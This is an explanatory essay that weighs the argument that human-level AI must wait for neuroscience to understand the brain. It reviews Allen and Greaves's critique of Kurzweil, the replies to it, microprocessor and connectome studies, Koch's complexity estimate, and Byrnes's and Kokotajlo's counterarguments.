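# Does human-level AI require understanding the human brain first?

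## The argument that brain science must come first, and the replies to it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all human intellectual work about as well as a human. Researchers disagree widely about when anyone will build it. Some argue that it will come late or never because human intelligence comes from the brain, nobody can build a mind before science explains one, and neuroscience is a long way from doing so. On this view, which can be called the brain-first argument, AI developers have to wait for advances in neuroscience.

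Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a much-quoted statement of this argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They were arguing against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The Singularity is the moment after which machine intelligence so far exceeds ours that nobody can foresee what follows. Kurzweil predicted it would come in 2045, based on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself increases.

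Kurzweil (2005) made two forecasts that readers often merge. He expected machines to match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century, and he described that as the precursor of the Singularity, which he dated to 2045. Someone could accept the earlier date and reject the later one.

### Three things a builder might have to understand

The definition of human-level AI given above concerns work and leaves out consciousness. Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* (2016), by contrast, treats a conscious machine and an intelligent one as nearly the same goal, and objects that nobody knows what consciousness is. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether an unconscious machine could do a chemist's job. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), a paper on engineering general AI, sets the goal as "machines with human-like intelligence",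 which could mean doing what people do or doing it the way they do. This matters because the more closely a machine has to resemble a human, the more plausible it is that its builders must study humans first.

"Understanding" is just as ambiguous. Someone who says that we do not understand intelligence well enough to build it may mean that builders must understand how the human brain's cells and circuits produce thought. They may mean that builders need a general theory of what lets any system, living or not, learn and reason. Or they may mean that builders must understand their finished machine well enough to explain how it arrives at its answers.

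These claims come apart in ordinary cases. The engineers who designed the pocket calculator understood arithmetic and understood their circuits, and they knew next to nothing about how a bookkeeper's brain adds up a column. A breeder who selects dogs for cleverness gets cleverer dogs without understanding the dog's brain, or intelligence, or how any particular puppy works things out. (The breeder does start from a working dog, which is a large advantage over an AI engineer.)

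Only the claim that builders must understand the brain implies that human-level AI has to wait for neuroscience. If builders need a theory of intelligence, mathematicians or computer scientists might supply it. If they need to understand their own machine, they can open it, change one part and run it again, which nobody can do so freely with a living brain. Yet writers easily move from one claim to another. *Toward the Starting Line* does so in one sentence, saying that we know little about how brains work, "so we have a limited scientific understanding of human-like intelligence". This follows only if knowledge of human-like intelligence must come from knowledge of brains, which is the point in dispute.

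Evidence that brain science has given AI researchers good ideas does not establish the brain-first claim that nobody could build human-level AI without it. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) quotes a remark from *Nature* in which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, comes close to that claim. To advance AI, he wrote, we need to "better understand the brain's workings at the algorithmic level". That means understanding the brain's procedures, which is less than a full account of its tissue. He also thought that AI might help brain science, since trying to turn intelligence into an algorithm could prove the best path to understanding the mind. If he is right about that, some of the brain science that supposedly must come first would arrive only after a good deal of the AI work.

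### The argument as premises

AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, broke the essay down into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Slightly condensed, they run:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, we need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, or a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain that we create from scratch.
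3. A detailed understanding of the brain is unlikely by 2045. We have barely begun, and nothing suggests the massive acceleration that the date would demand.
4. Duplicating brains is unlikely by 2045. Even with good scans, we would need to know how the scanned parts behave, and we know little about that.
5. Creating an equivalent from scratch is unlikely by 2045. AI research looks far from it and does not seem to be improving exponentially.

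Therefore we will not have human-level AI by 2045.

Allen and Greaves set out to deny a Singularity by 2045. AI Impacts has them denying human-level AI by that date, which is a stronger claim than the essay's title makes, because human-level AI is the earlier and easier event on Kurzweil's schedule. If the premises support anything, they support the stronger claim, since all of them concern getting the software for a human-level machine.

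Hardly anyone contests the premise about software. Engadget quotes Kurzweil himself in 2006 as saying that powerful hardware would not be enough and that "we need to understand the principles of operation of the human intelligence". He proposed reverse-engineering the brain and expected that work to speed up exponentially, as biology had. So in 2011 the two sides agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought that human-level AI depended on understanding the brain, but they disagreed about how quickly that could be achieved. The dispute was not new. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves had not engaged with his 2005 book, and he listed "the brain is too complicated" among the objections that had followed his 1999 book.

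*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) raises a doubt about both sides of the argument. It describes a common view that engineers will first match the brain's computing capacity and then write suitable software for it. It cites the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compared the trillions of connections in a brain with the billions in the largest networks of the time. The paper calls it a fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain, and says a growing number of researchers question that view. If they are right and the body matters too, even a complete science of the brain would not be enough to build human-level AI.

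Allen and Greaves attribute the slow progress of neuroscience to what they call the "complexity brake", in which researchers find they need more specialised knowledge the more they learn about a natural system. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they grant that the brain is "a finite set of neurons" and that the growth in complexity will one day end. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion that understanding the brain will come late, and concluding that it will never come requires a further premise. *Emotional control* (2011) suggests one, the "complexity conundrum", which holds that perhaps any intelligence can grasp only systems simpler than the one that supports it, so that no brain could ever understand a brain. The paper itself calls this question "handwaving", and the idea has an obvious gap, because thousands of neuroscientists work on the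 brain and write down what they find, so the discipline as a whole might understand what no single brain can.

The essay's case about duplicating brains rests on an analogy with birds, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. Simulating a bird's flight in software would require a complete diagram of its anatomy and also knowledge of how everything works together. A scan gives the structure but not the behaviour. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a wiring map would be enough. It is less clear how much someone copying a brain would need to know about its parts, and whether that knowledge would amount to understanding the brain.

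The premise about building from scratch is a judgement, made in 2011, about the progress of AI research rather than about neuroscience, so it could be false even if every claim about the brain were true. Allen and Greaves also make a claim that would rule out this route regardless of the state of AI. They write that without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition", we cannot create the software that could set off the Singularity. *Existential risk from AI*, an online argument map, reproduces the sentence. Read strictly, it makes all three routes depend on understanding cognition, and the brain-first argument follows directly. But nothing in the numbered steps supports this claim, and someone who doubts that builders need brain science will doubt it first.

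AI Impacts has a more general complaint. It finds that the essay gives too little support for its claims about the pace of either field, and that other people with at least as much expertise disagree with those claims. It says the essay needs a comparable measure of what brain science and AI have each achieved and how fast each is moving. The complaint is a good one, because even if progress is slow and the goal is far away, nobody can estimate when a field will reach it without knowing how much work remains.

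Even if each of the three routes is unlikely to succeed, we can't yet be confident that all three will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of failing by 2045. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a single obstacle blocks all the routes, the chance stays at 80 per cent. The argument therefore needs a common obstacle, and the complexity brake is meant to be one. AI Impacts records that Allen and Greaves apply the brake to AI research as well as to neuroscience. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) likewise uses it to suggest that a machine improving itself might meet problems that grow harder faster than the machine grows cleverer. But the brake may not affect people who study the brain and people who are free to design whatever works in the same way, and Allen and Greaves's examples,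 such as the discovery of neuroplasticity, come from brain science.

### The replies

The oldest reply distinguishes a system's function from the physical mechanism that carries it out. In *Brain vs. Machine* (2011), the physiologist Dennis Bray sees "every reason to be optimistic" about how far machines can perform the same mental functions as people, and treats making synthetic brain tissue as a separate question. Similarly, a commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a thread about Allen's essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence.

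Another reply is that engineers can build a system that no one person fully understands. They divide the design into parts and agree on interfaces, which describe what each part takes from the others and gives to them. The team that designs a computer's memory has to know what the processor will request and how quickly, but needs to know almost nothing about what happens inside the processor.

The remaining reply is that much of the understanding is unnecessary. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. In training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on many examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up following. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* observes that programmers often turn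 to machine learning because they do not know how they themselves do something, such as sorting photographs. One commenter in the LessWrong thread makes a similar point by citing the statistician Leo Breiman, who contrasted analysts who begin from an assumed model of nature with analysts who let an algorithm fit the data and judge it by its accuracy on cases it has not seen.

Another reply is that a brain could be copied without being understood. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, published within days of Allen's essay, Cannon (2011) argued that scanners already let people model systems they do not understand, and that a detailed enough model of a brain would think whether or not anyone knew how. He conceded to Allen that the model must capture how the brain changes over time as well as its layout. His argument relies on scanning technology improving until it can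 record both, which is the same kind of forecast as Kurzweil's and needs the same sort of evidence.

These replies don't apply to some versions of the brain-first argument, which are about the brain itself. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code* holds that nobody will boost brains with implants or upload minds until scientists work out the neural code, the rules by which the firing of brain cells carries information. A device that has to exchange thoughts with a brain must presumably use the brain's own code, but a machine that only has to draft contracts or prove theorems does not need it.

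### What a forecast has to do with it

For a forecaster, the dispute is about whether the pace of neuroscience limits the pace of AI. Human-level AI arrives when the first route to the software succeeds. If every route requires an explanation of the brain, human-level AI cannot arrive before that explanation, however much money or computing power is available. If even one route does not require it, AI could arrive even if neuroscience made no progress for fifty years, and it could also stall for unrelated reasons while neuroscience advanced. A middle position is that a discovery about the brain would bring the date forward, but AI would not have to wait for one.

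*Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collects technologists' answers to a question from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum: "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" The answers are too old to use as forecasts now, but they show how people based their predicted dates on a route to human-level AI or on a definition of it.

| Respondent | What the answer measures | Date | What the date rests on |
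|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson, author of *The Age of Em* | Machines that displace brains in almost all job tasks | Within about a century, or two to four centuries | The shorter date needs brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) |
| Ray Kurzweil, futurist | Matching humans where humans are still superior | By 2029 | No route given |
| Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* | Human-level AI | A small number of decades is "credible" | Hardware soon, algorithms hard to predict |
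| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | Cheap devices with a brain's raw computing power | "Soon" | Computing gets ten times cheaper every five years |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | Reading and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people | Perhaps 20 to 50 years | New techniques, perhaps fairly different from those of 2017 |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | Machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans | Well over 100 years | No route given |
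| Ruchir Puri, IBM | A list that includes caring, empathy and ingenuity | "A while" | No route given |
| Martine Rothblatt, Terasem Movement | Computers as capable as the brain | This century | No route given |

Hanson is more open than anyone else about how much his dates for human-level AI depend on how it is reached. Removing emulation alone makes his estimate one to three centuries later. He had favoured emulation for years, and *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), a blog post about an interview with him, supports that view on the grounds that nature has already optimised the brain, so AI would probably not get far in the near term without exploiting the one model available. The blogger still thought that emulation might take more than fifty years, a forecast that depends on copying the brain rather than explaining it.

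None of the eight respondents says that human-level AI depends on a scientific explanation of the brain, though some may have believed it without saying so in their short magazine answers. Still, much of the spread in their predictions has other causes. Schmidhuber's "soon" is a prediction about hardware, which by Allen and Greaves's first premise doesn't settle anything about software. Brooks predicted more than a century only after changing the question to ask for consciousness as well as intelligence, and he allowed 50 to 100 years for a machine to match a dog.

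## What it would take to understand the brain, and how far neuroscience has got

Whether a detailed understanding of the brain is likely by 2045 depends on what counts as one. Neuroscientists often use a scheme that the vision researcher David Marr published in 1982, with three levels of understanding for a system that processes information. At the computational level, one knows what problem the system solves. At the algorithmic level, one knows the procedure it follows and how it represents information. At the implementation level, one knows which physical parts carry out the procedure. In a brain, these are the neurons, the synapses that connect them, and the channels in their membranes that let electric current through.

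Someone can understand the brain well at one level and poorly at another. For example, a person with closed eyes can point towards a barking dog. The problem the brain solves is to work out a direction from the sound at two ears. Part of its procedure is to compare arrival times, since a bark from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. Physiologists have long known this, but they still argue about how neurons in mammals make the comparison and whether neurons in birds do it the same way.

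We therefore understand how the brain locates sounds at the computational level, but only partly at the level of implementation. For the abilities that human-level AI would need, such as planning an experiment or following a legal argument, we also lack understanding above the level of implementation, because nobody can write down the procedure people use. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, note a similar gap for brain regions, where neuroscientists generally do not know how a region's outputs depend on its inputs.

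Much of the evidence that neuroscience is slow concerns implementation, whereas Hassabis, in the remark quoted earlier, asked for the algorithmic level. Neuroscience could be a century away from fully explaining brain tissue and much closer to understanding the procedures the brain uses. But neuroscientists mostly hope to find those procedures by studying the tissue, and research on very small nervous systems gives some idea of how well that works.

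### Thirty neurons, and three hundred

Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of roughly thirty neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the muscles of the stomach. *Neurobiological reduction*, a paper on explaining behaviour through cells, describes one network within it as arguably the best understood neural circuit. Greenberg and Manor modelled that network in more detail than usual, with five types of neuron instead of three groups. They showed that its normal rhythm depends on a particular potassium current acting together with a short-term weakening of the synapses. But their model had almost fifty interlocking equations, and they could not see from it how the mechanism worked, so they went back to a simpler model to explain the rhythm.

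This was a limited failure. Greenberg and Manor knew what the circuit did and had a model that did it too, but they lacked an explanation that a person could follow. They may already have understood the circuit by another standard, which Jonas and Kording discuss and which comes from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. He held that you understand a thing when you can repair it. For a piece of brain, that would mean describing its inputs and outputs so accurately that an engineer could replace it with a synthetic part. An accurate model of fifty equations might allow that even if nobody could explain in plain words why it worked.

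The worm *C. elegans* has just over 300 neurons. Biologist Gerry Rubin joined the British laboratory that was mapping them as a graduate student in 1971. He recalls that the team had bought a large computer, took about two years to realise that it was not nearly powerful enough, and then traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints (IBTimes Australia, *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*). Biologists have therefore had a whole animal's connectome (the map of its neurons and their connections) for decades, and they can tie some single neurons to behaviour, because damaging one of them can change what the worm does. But the map did not give them a general way to infer neurons' function from their wiring. As late as 2017, Jonas and Kording knew of no algorithm for doing so that went much beyond sorting neurons into types.

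### A microprocessor as the laboratory animal

A wiring map doesn't show what the neurons are doing, so a shortage of data could still be the problem. Jonas and Kording tested that explanation on a system that was already understood and for which they had all the data, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and repeats. If the methods of neuroscience are sound, they should lead an investigator towards something like that description.

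An earlier group had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. From this they built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each and could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a level of detail no neuroscientist has for a brain. This produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

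In one experiment, which imitated the study of brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced each of the chip's transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 1,565 cases the damage made no difference. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The transistors needed for only one game belong to small general-purpose circuits such as adders, which the three games use in different ways, but an investigator who didn't know the design might conclude that some were *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording call the result "grossly misleading".

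They got similar results when they recorded activity. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as neurons in the visual system appear to do, but none of the five transistors they show directly helps set brightness. When they averaged the switching over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like those in brain recordings, though the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip physically has only one type.

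Some of the methods did recover true facts. Jonas and Kording used a statistical test of whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The best result came from compressing the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Two of these matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But someone who knew only these facts could not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

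Jonas and Kording stress that brains differ from chips in many ways. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved rather than being designed by engineers. Their experiments were also limited. They recorded only the start-up of three games, and they say the damage experiment would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A good experimenter who closely controls what an animal sees and does may learn more than they did. However, several of the differences make the chip easier to study than a brain, since it is small, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can alter any part of it at will.

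The experiment therefore counts strongly against the idea that neuroscience mainly needs more data. Jonas and Kording had complete data and still did not know what to look for. They say the most obvious help would have been better theories, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

The 6502 example also shows that analyzing a system can be much harder than building it. A small team designed the chip in a few years, yet the standard methods of neuroscience, a far larger profession, do not recover that design from the finished chip. This doesn't make the brain any easier to understand, but it weakens the argument that we couldn't build such a system because we can't work out how the existing one operates.

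### How much of the wiring is on record

The data have grown much since 2017. The first wiring map of a whole adult fly brain, from a female, appeared in 2024. MICrONS, a project in which more than 150 neuroscientists spent seven years studying one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, published its results in 2025. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* describes how the researchers first recorded the tissue's activity while the mouse watched films. They then cut the sample into about 25,000 slices, photographed these with electron microscopes, and used AI software to reconstruct the cells and connections.

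In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google made with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). The map contains more than 166,000 neurons (*O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*) and 300 million synapses (*Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, The New Indian Express). The human figures below come from the Allen Institute, a brain research institute that Paul Allen founded.

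| Nervous tissue | Neurons | Synapses | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole worm | Just over 300 | Thousands | Complete, traced by hand |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | Over 300 million | Complete, traced by software that people corrected |
| Mouse cortex, one cubic millimetre | Over 200,000 | 523 million | Covers the sample only |
| Human brain | About 86 billion | Nearly a quadrillion (10¹⁵) | Far out of reach at this level of detail |

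The largest complete map grew about 550-fold from the worm to the fly. A human map would have to be another 500,000 times larger. If maps kept growing at the same exponential rate, going from the fly to the human would take a little over twice as long as going from the worm to the fly, which took decades. That forecast is poor because it rests on only two maps, and the rate may well rise now that software does most of the tracing. Newer methods may also avoid the slicing. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* reports on one that tags each neuron with a molecular barcode and reads which barcodes meet at a synapse. So far its inventors have used it on a little over 1,000 neurons in one circuit of the mouse brain.

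Boxuan Zhao, who led that work, compares the brain to a computer's central processor and says you can't understand its function without knowing how everything is wired together. He may be right, but Jonas and Kording knew all the wiring in a processor and still fell well short of understanding it, so the wiring is at most one of the things they needed. Nuno da Costa of MICrONS says, more carefully, that having the circuit diagram puts someone in a better position to fix a broken radio.

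These maps do let researchers test ideas they could previously only argue about. Three studies published with the male fly map trace circuits for vision, taste and social behaviour. The MICrONS data include both wiring and activity from the same piece of tissue, whereas a connectome alone shows only wiring. According to the New Indian Express, researchers will need many more fly maps to learn how much one fly's brain differs from another's.

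### The complexity brake

That last point is an instance of Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Once a map shows how a fly's neurons connect, researchers have to ask which connections vary, and why. In the longer extract from their essay that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves explain why they expect this problem to be unusually severe in the brain. They say a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and experience have refined every structure in the brain individually, so closer study reveals more variation. Kling, an economist, thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics.

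Variation can't be the whole difficulty, though, because Jonas and Kording's methods failed on a machine with identical transistors. Those methods lacked the right concepts for describing what the transistors were doing together. Allen and Greaves partly allow for this, since they expect the pace of progress to depend on the "arrival of powerful new theories" as well as on the complexity brake. Such theories are hard to predict, and one might remove much of the apparent complexity at once.

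A commenter on Kling's post made this objection using the example of Newton, who simplified a world that had looked hopelessly complex. Another commenter answered that Newton revealed complexity nobody had known was there. Both are right, since after Newton astronomers could predict the planets far better but also had more open questions than before. The brake is a claim about the number of open questions, but an unanswered question would delay an engineer only if the design depended on it. A growing list of other questions does not show that the ones a design depends on are getting harder to answer.

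### Koch's ten million years

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who had recently become chief scientific officer of Allen's institute, addressed the difficulty in *Modular Biological Complexity* (Koch, 2012). He was responding to claims that computers would be able to simulate a human brain fully within a decade, and that we would therefore understand it. Koch replied that living systems have huge numbers of components of many kinds, which interact on scales from nanometres to metres and from microseconds to years. He argued that to understand such systems completely, researchers must probe a large fraction of those interactions, by experiment or on a computer.

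The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains the calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch counts possible interactions with Bell numbers. The Bell number B(n) is the number of ways to divide n different things into groups. For three things it is 5: all separate, all together, or any one of the three pairs with the third thing alone. For ten things it is 115,975. Koch took the visual cortex to have 2 million neurons and calculated that working through the possibilities would take about 10 million years, even if the tools for examining interactions kept improving exponentially, as computer chips have under Moore's law.

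A rough calculation shows where this comes from. B(2,000,000) has about 9.6 million digits. If researchers could examine ten times as many groupings each year as the year before, their capacity would gain one digit a year, and it would take close to 10 million years before they could examine them all. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, is much slower and would give more than 60 million years. Exponential progress, on which Kurzweil relies, doesn't help much against a number that grows faster than exponentially.

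Koch's solution is that the components may form modules. If ten components fall into two modules of five, each module has B(5) = 52 internal groupings, and the two modules can be either together or apart, which adds 2. The total is 52 + 52 + 2 = 106, instead of 115,975. For 2 million neurons, a single layer of modules would not be enough, because 200,000 modules of ten would still have an impossible number of groupings among themselves. But if the modules form larger modules, again in tens, at every level, the total comes to about 26 billion. That is still a lot of experiments, but the number has 11 digits instead of 9.6 million digits.

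The saving depends on each module acting as a single unit towards the others, so that investigators can ignore its insides while they study the rest. Herbert Simon called systems that come close to this nearly decomposable, and the 6502 processor is one. By Koch's method of counting, its 3,510 transistors have a Bell number more than 8,000 digits long. Undergraduates still learn how such processors work, because they can study registers and adders without tracking individual transistors. The ten million years are therefore a worst case, in which investigators know nothing about how the parts group together.

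Researchers have not settled how far brains resemble chips in this respect. Jogalekar thinks modules are the common-sense view, but he doubts that anyone can define them yet and worries that they might change from moment to moment. *Leveraging heterogeneity for neural computation with fading memory*, a modelling study of cortical circuits, proposes grouping components into tentative building blocks, but says that nobody has a clear idea of how much detail is needed to describe them adequately. Jonas and Kording point out that very different cells sit side by side even in the primary visual cortex, which researchers have studied intensively.

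Some newer evidence favours modules. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reports on a study of the mouse's motor cortex, which most atlases had divided into two areas. The researchers analysed 547 experiments that traced where each small patch of the cortex sends its signals, and grouped patches with similar targets into 16 subareas. They then traced individual neurons and examined cell types, and both methods pointed to the same 16. Because the three methods agree, the boundaries are unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. But the wiring alone doesn't show what each subarea does with its inputs, and investigators need to know that before they can ignore the details inside it.

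Kurzweil replies that one can model an organ without modelling each of its cells. An artificial pancreas, for example, measures a diabetic's blood sugar and delivers insulin to match, and its designers did not have to simulate pancreatic cells. The principle is sound, and it is the same one that lets a student ignore transistors. It is easiest to apply when someone can already state what the organ does. One sentence is enough to describe regulating blood sugar, but nobody can state what most of the brain does. It is also not obvious in advance which details are safe to drop. In the crustacean stomach circuit, the normal rhythm turned out to depend on one potassium current, which a modeller who had decided to ignore cell chemistry would have left out.

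### Whether a brain can understand a brain

Some people think the work could never succeed, however long it took. A saying usually attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh is that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The reply is the same as for the complexity conundrum, that a discipline can understand what no single brain can. No neuroscientist has to remember all 1.6 petabytes of the MICrONS data, for instance.

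The philosopher Colin McGinn offered a more careful version in 1989. A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to explain it, just as a dog cannot learn long division. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to whatever in the brain produces consciousness. He may be right, and it's hard to think of an observation that would settle the question. But his argument is about consciousness, which this report's definition of human-level AI leaves out. Extending it to reasoning or planning would require a separate argument that those too are beyond human concepts, and neuroscience's partial successes with hearing and movement are no evidence for that.

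In his 2018 blog post *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni finds it odd that almost all neuroscientists say we collectively know next to nothing about the brain, yet almost all believe they personally know quite a lot. He thinks they confuse what a community knows with what any one member can understand, and he expects only the community's knowledge to grow much.

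Yarkoni illustrates this with deliberately rough arithmetic. Suppose neuroscience now has 0.1 per cent of all there is to know about the brain. To reach 100 per cent in 200 years, its knowledge would have to grow by 3.5 per cent a year, which he finds quite believable. In this example, the complexity brake would mean discovering that the starting figure was too high. If it was really 0.01 per cent, reaching 100 per cent at the same growth rate would take about 67 years longer. Allen and Greaves would presumably object to the assumption of steady growth, and Yarkoni offers no evidence for it, but the calculation shows that even a tenfold mistake about the size of the task needn't make it hopeless.

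Yarkoni does not expect anyone to notice when the task is finished. No one could absorb all that knowledge without help from AI, so neuroscientists would keep asking questions the literature had already answered. He believes this happens now. Many researchers want to know the core function of the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people are left to their own thoughts. In Yarkoni's view, they already know which kinds of thinking go with activity in the network, such as remembering one's past and imagining one's future. They feel something is missing because they want one simple explanation, and he thinks there probably isn't one.

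Yarkoni may be too quick to call that question answered. In Marr's terms, a list of the kinds of thinking associated with a network is at best a start on the computational level. It leaves out the procedure, which is what a builder hoping to borrow from the brain would most want. Yarkoni concedes that nobody has a satisfying computational account of the network and that plenty remains to be learned about its cells and circuits. Still, his distinction affects how much weight a forecaster should give to neuroscientists who say that we barely understand the brain. Some of them are describing the state of the science, while others mean that they haven't met an explanation simple enough for them to grasp, which could remain true however much the field learns.

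## Whether builders must know how nature does it

Slow progress in neuroscience delays human-level AI only if builders need the explanation neuroscientists are looking for. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that they mostly do not. He thinks explaining how a piece of brain works is a far bigger job than writing a program that does the same useful thing.

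Part of Byrnes's case is that neural circuits can be hard to explain. A neuron's main job is to turn incoming signals into outgoing ones, but it also has perhaps dozens of side effects (a branch of a neuron is also a tiny spring, for example), and natural selection will exploit any that help. Someone who wants to explain a circuit may therefore have to measure stresses on cell membranes, or chemicals with no obvious connection to firing, and may still be able to offer only a simulation. Byrnes takes an example from a history of brain science, though he admits he did not check it. Researchers have argued for over half a century about two models of the cells in a frog's eye that detect insects, and even a wiring map of a motion-detecting circuit in flies did not settle which model was right.

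The other part is about function. The crustacean stomach circuit, which researchers have struggled for decades to explain, produces a rhythm, and Byrnes can produce a rhythm in one line of Python. The potassium current that turned out to matter so much matters to someone explaining the crab. A programmer who wants a rhythm can ignore it. (A rhythm fit to work a crab's stomach would take more than one line, since it has to drive several muscles in the right order, but it would still be a short program.)

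Byrnes generalises from this, arguing that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and can write ordinary code that does the same. He reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a useful computation should be explainable in terms of those regularities. He is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, predicting and choosing actions.

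He makes an exception for evolved instincts, which he locates mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinctive response might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499 others. It would survive because it helped on balance, but nobody could give a simple account of what it computes. He therefore concludes that the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to understand than those of a worm with a hundred neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or might matter only once in five generations, whereas human intelligence is a known set of abilities that builders can aim for.

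The exception may cover more than instincts such as fear and hunger, which an AI drafting contracts could do without. Byrnes says in the discussion under his post that signals from outside the neocortex guide its learning, for instance by marking human speech as worth attention. A builder would have to supply those signals or some substitute for them.

A programmer can write code for a rhythm because everyone knows exactly what a rhythm is. A bigger difficulty is that we can't specify "invent new technology", which is on Byrnes's list of human abilities, in the same way, even though we can recognise it. He concedes that his belief that we already vaguely understand the neocortex's algorithms is a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". Separating function from mechanism means builders don't have to explain cells, but it doesn't help them build something they can't define.

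### What the brain's complexity is evidence of

Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a forum post from January 2021, that the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that anything with its abilities must be intricate too. He writes about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world even if it falls short of people in some respects, but his argument applies equally to human-level AI.

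Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for human-level AI. Natural selection would still favour intricate brains like ours, which get the same abilities from a smaller size and less experience. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and cause problems at birth, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances to kill an animal. An engineer with a warehouse full of computers doesn't face these limits.

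An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, someone might think that human-level AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to build, and that the brain would be complicated with a probability of 99 per cent if AI is hard and 97 per cent if it is easy. On learning that the brain is complicated, this person should raise the probability of "hard" from 50 per cent to about 50.5. Kokotajlo is right to say "almost" nothing, because the change is small but not zero. A simple brain would have been three times as likely if AI were easy, and anyone who would have counted it as evidence that AI is easy has to count a complicated brain as slight evidence that AI is hard.

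Sceptics often name some property X that is important to how the brain works, that nobody knows how to give an AI, and that evolution took a long time to produce. They infer that AI is far away. Kokotajlo replies that this inference fails unless they can show that X is probably necessary for transformative AI and that people will not figure X out fairly quickly once AI systems have enough size and training time, which he takes to be the key variables.

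A friend who read Kokotajlo's draft suggested several differences between brains and AI. Brains probably do not learn by the method programmers use to train neural networks, cells other than neurons may contribute to the brain's computing, and brains can repurpose tissue after damage. These may all be real differences, but the list includes no reason to think that an AI needs any of them. The same is true of Allen and Greaves's observation that evolution has individually refined every structure in the brain. Kokotajlo thinks someone could make a good case based on data efficiency (how little experience a learner needs), though it did not persuade him.

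The test puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is far off. Anyone who says it is near has a burden too, since an unexplained X might turn out to be necessary even though nobody has shown that it is. Kokotajlo's argument only removes a reason to expect a long wait. For a reason to expect a short one, he turns to the history of flight.

### Engines, control and the first aeroplane

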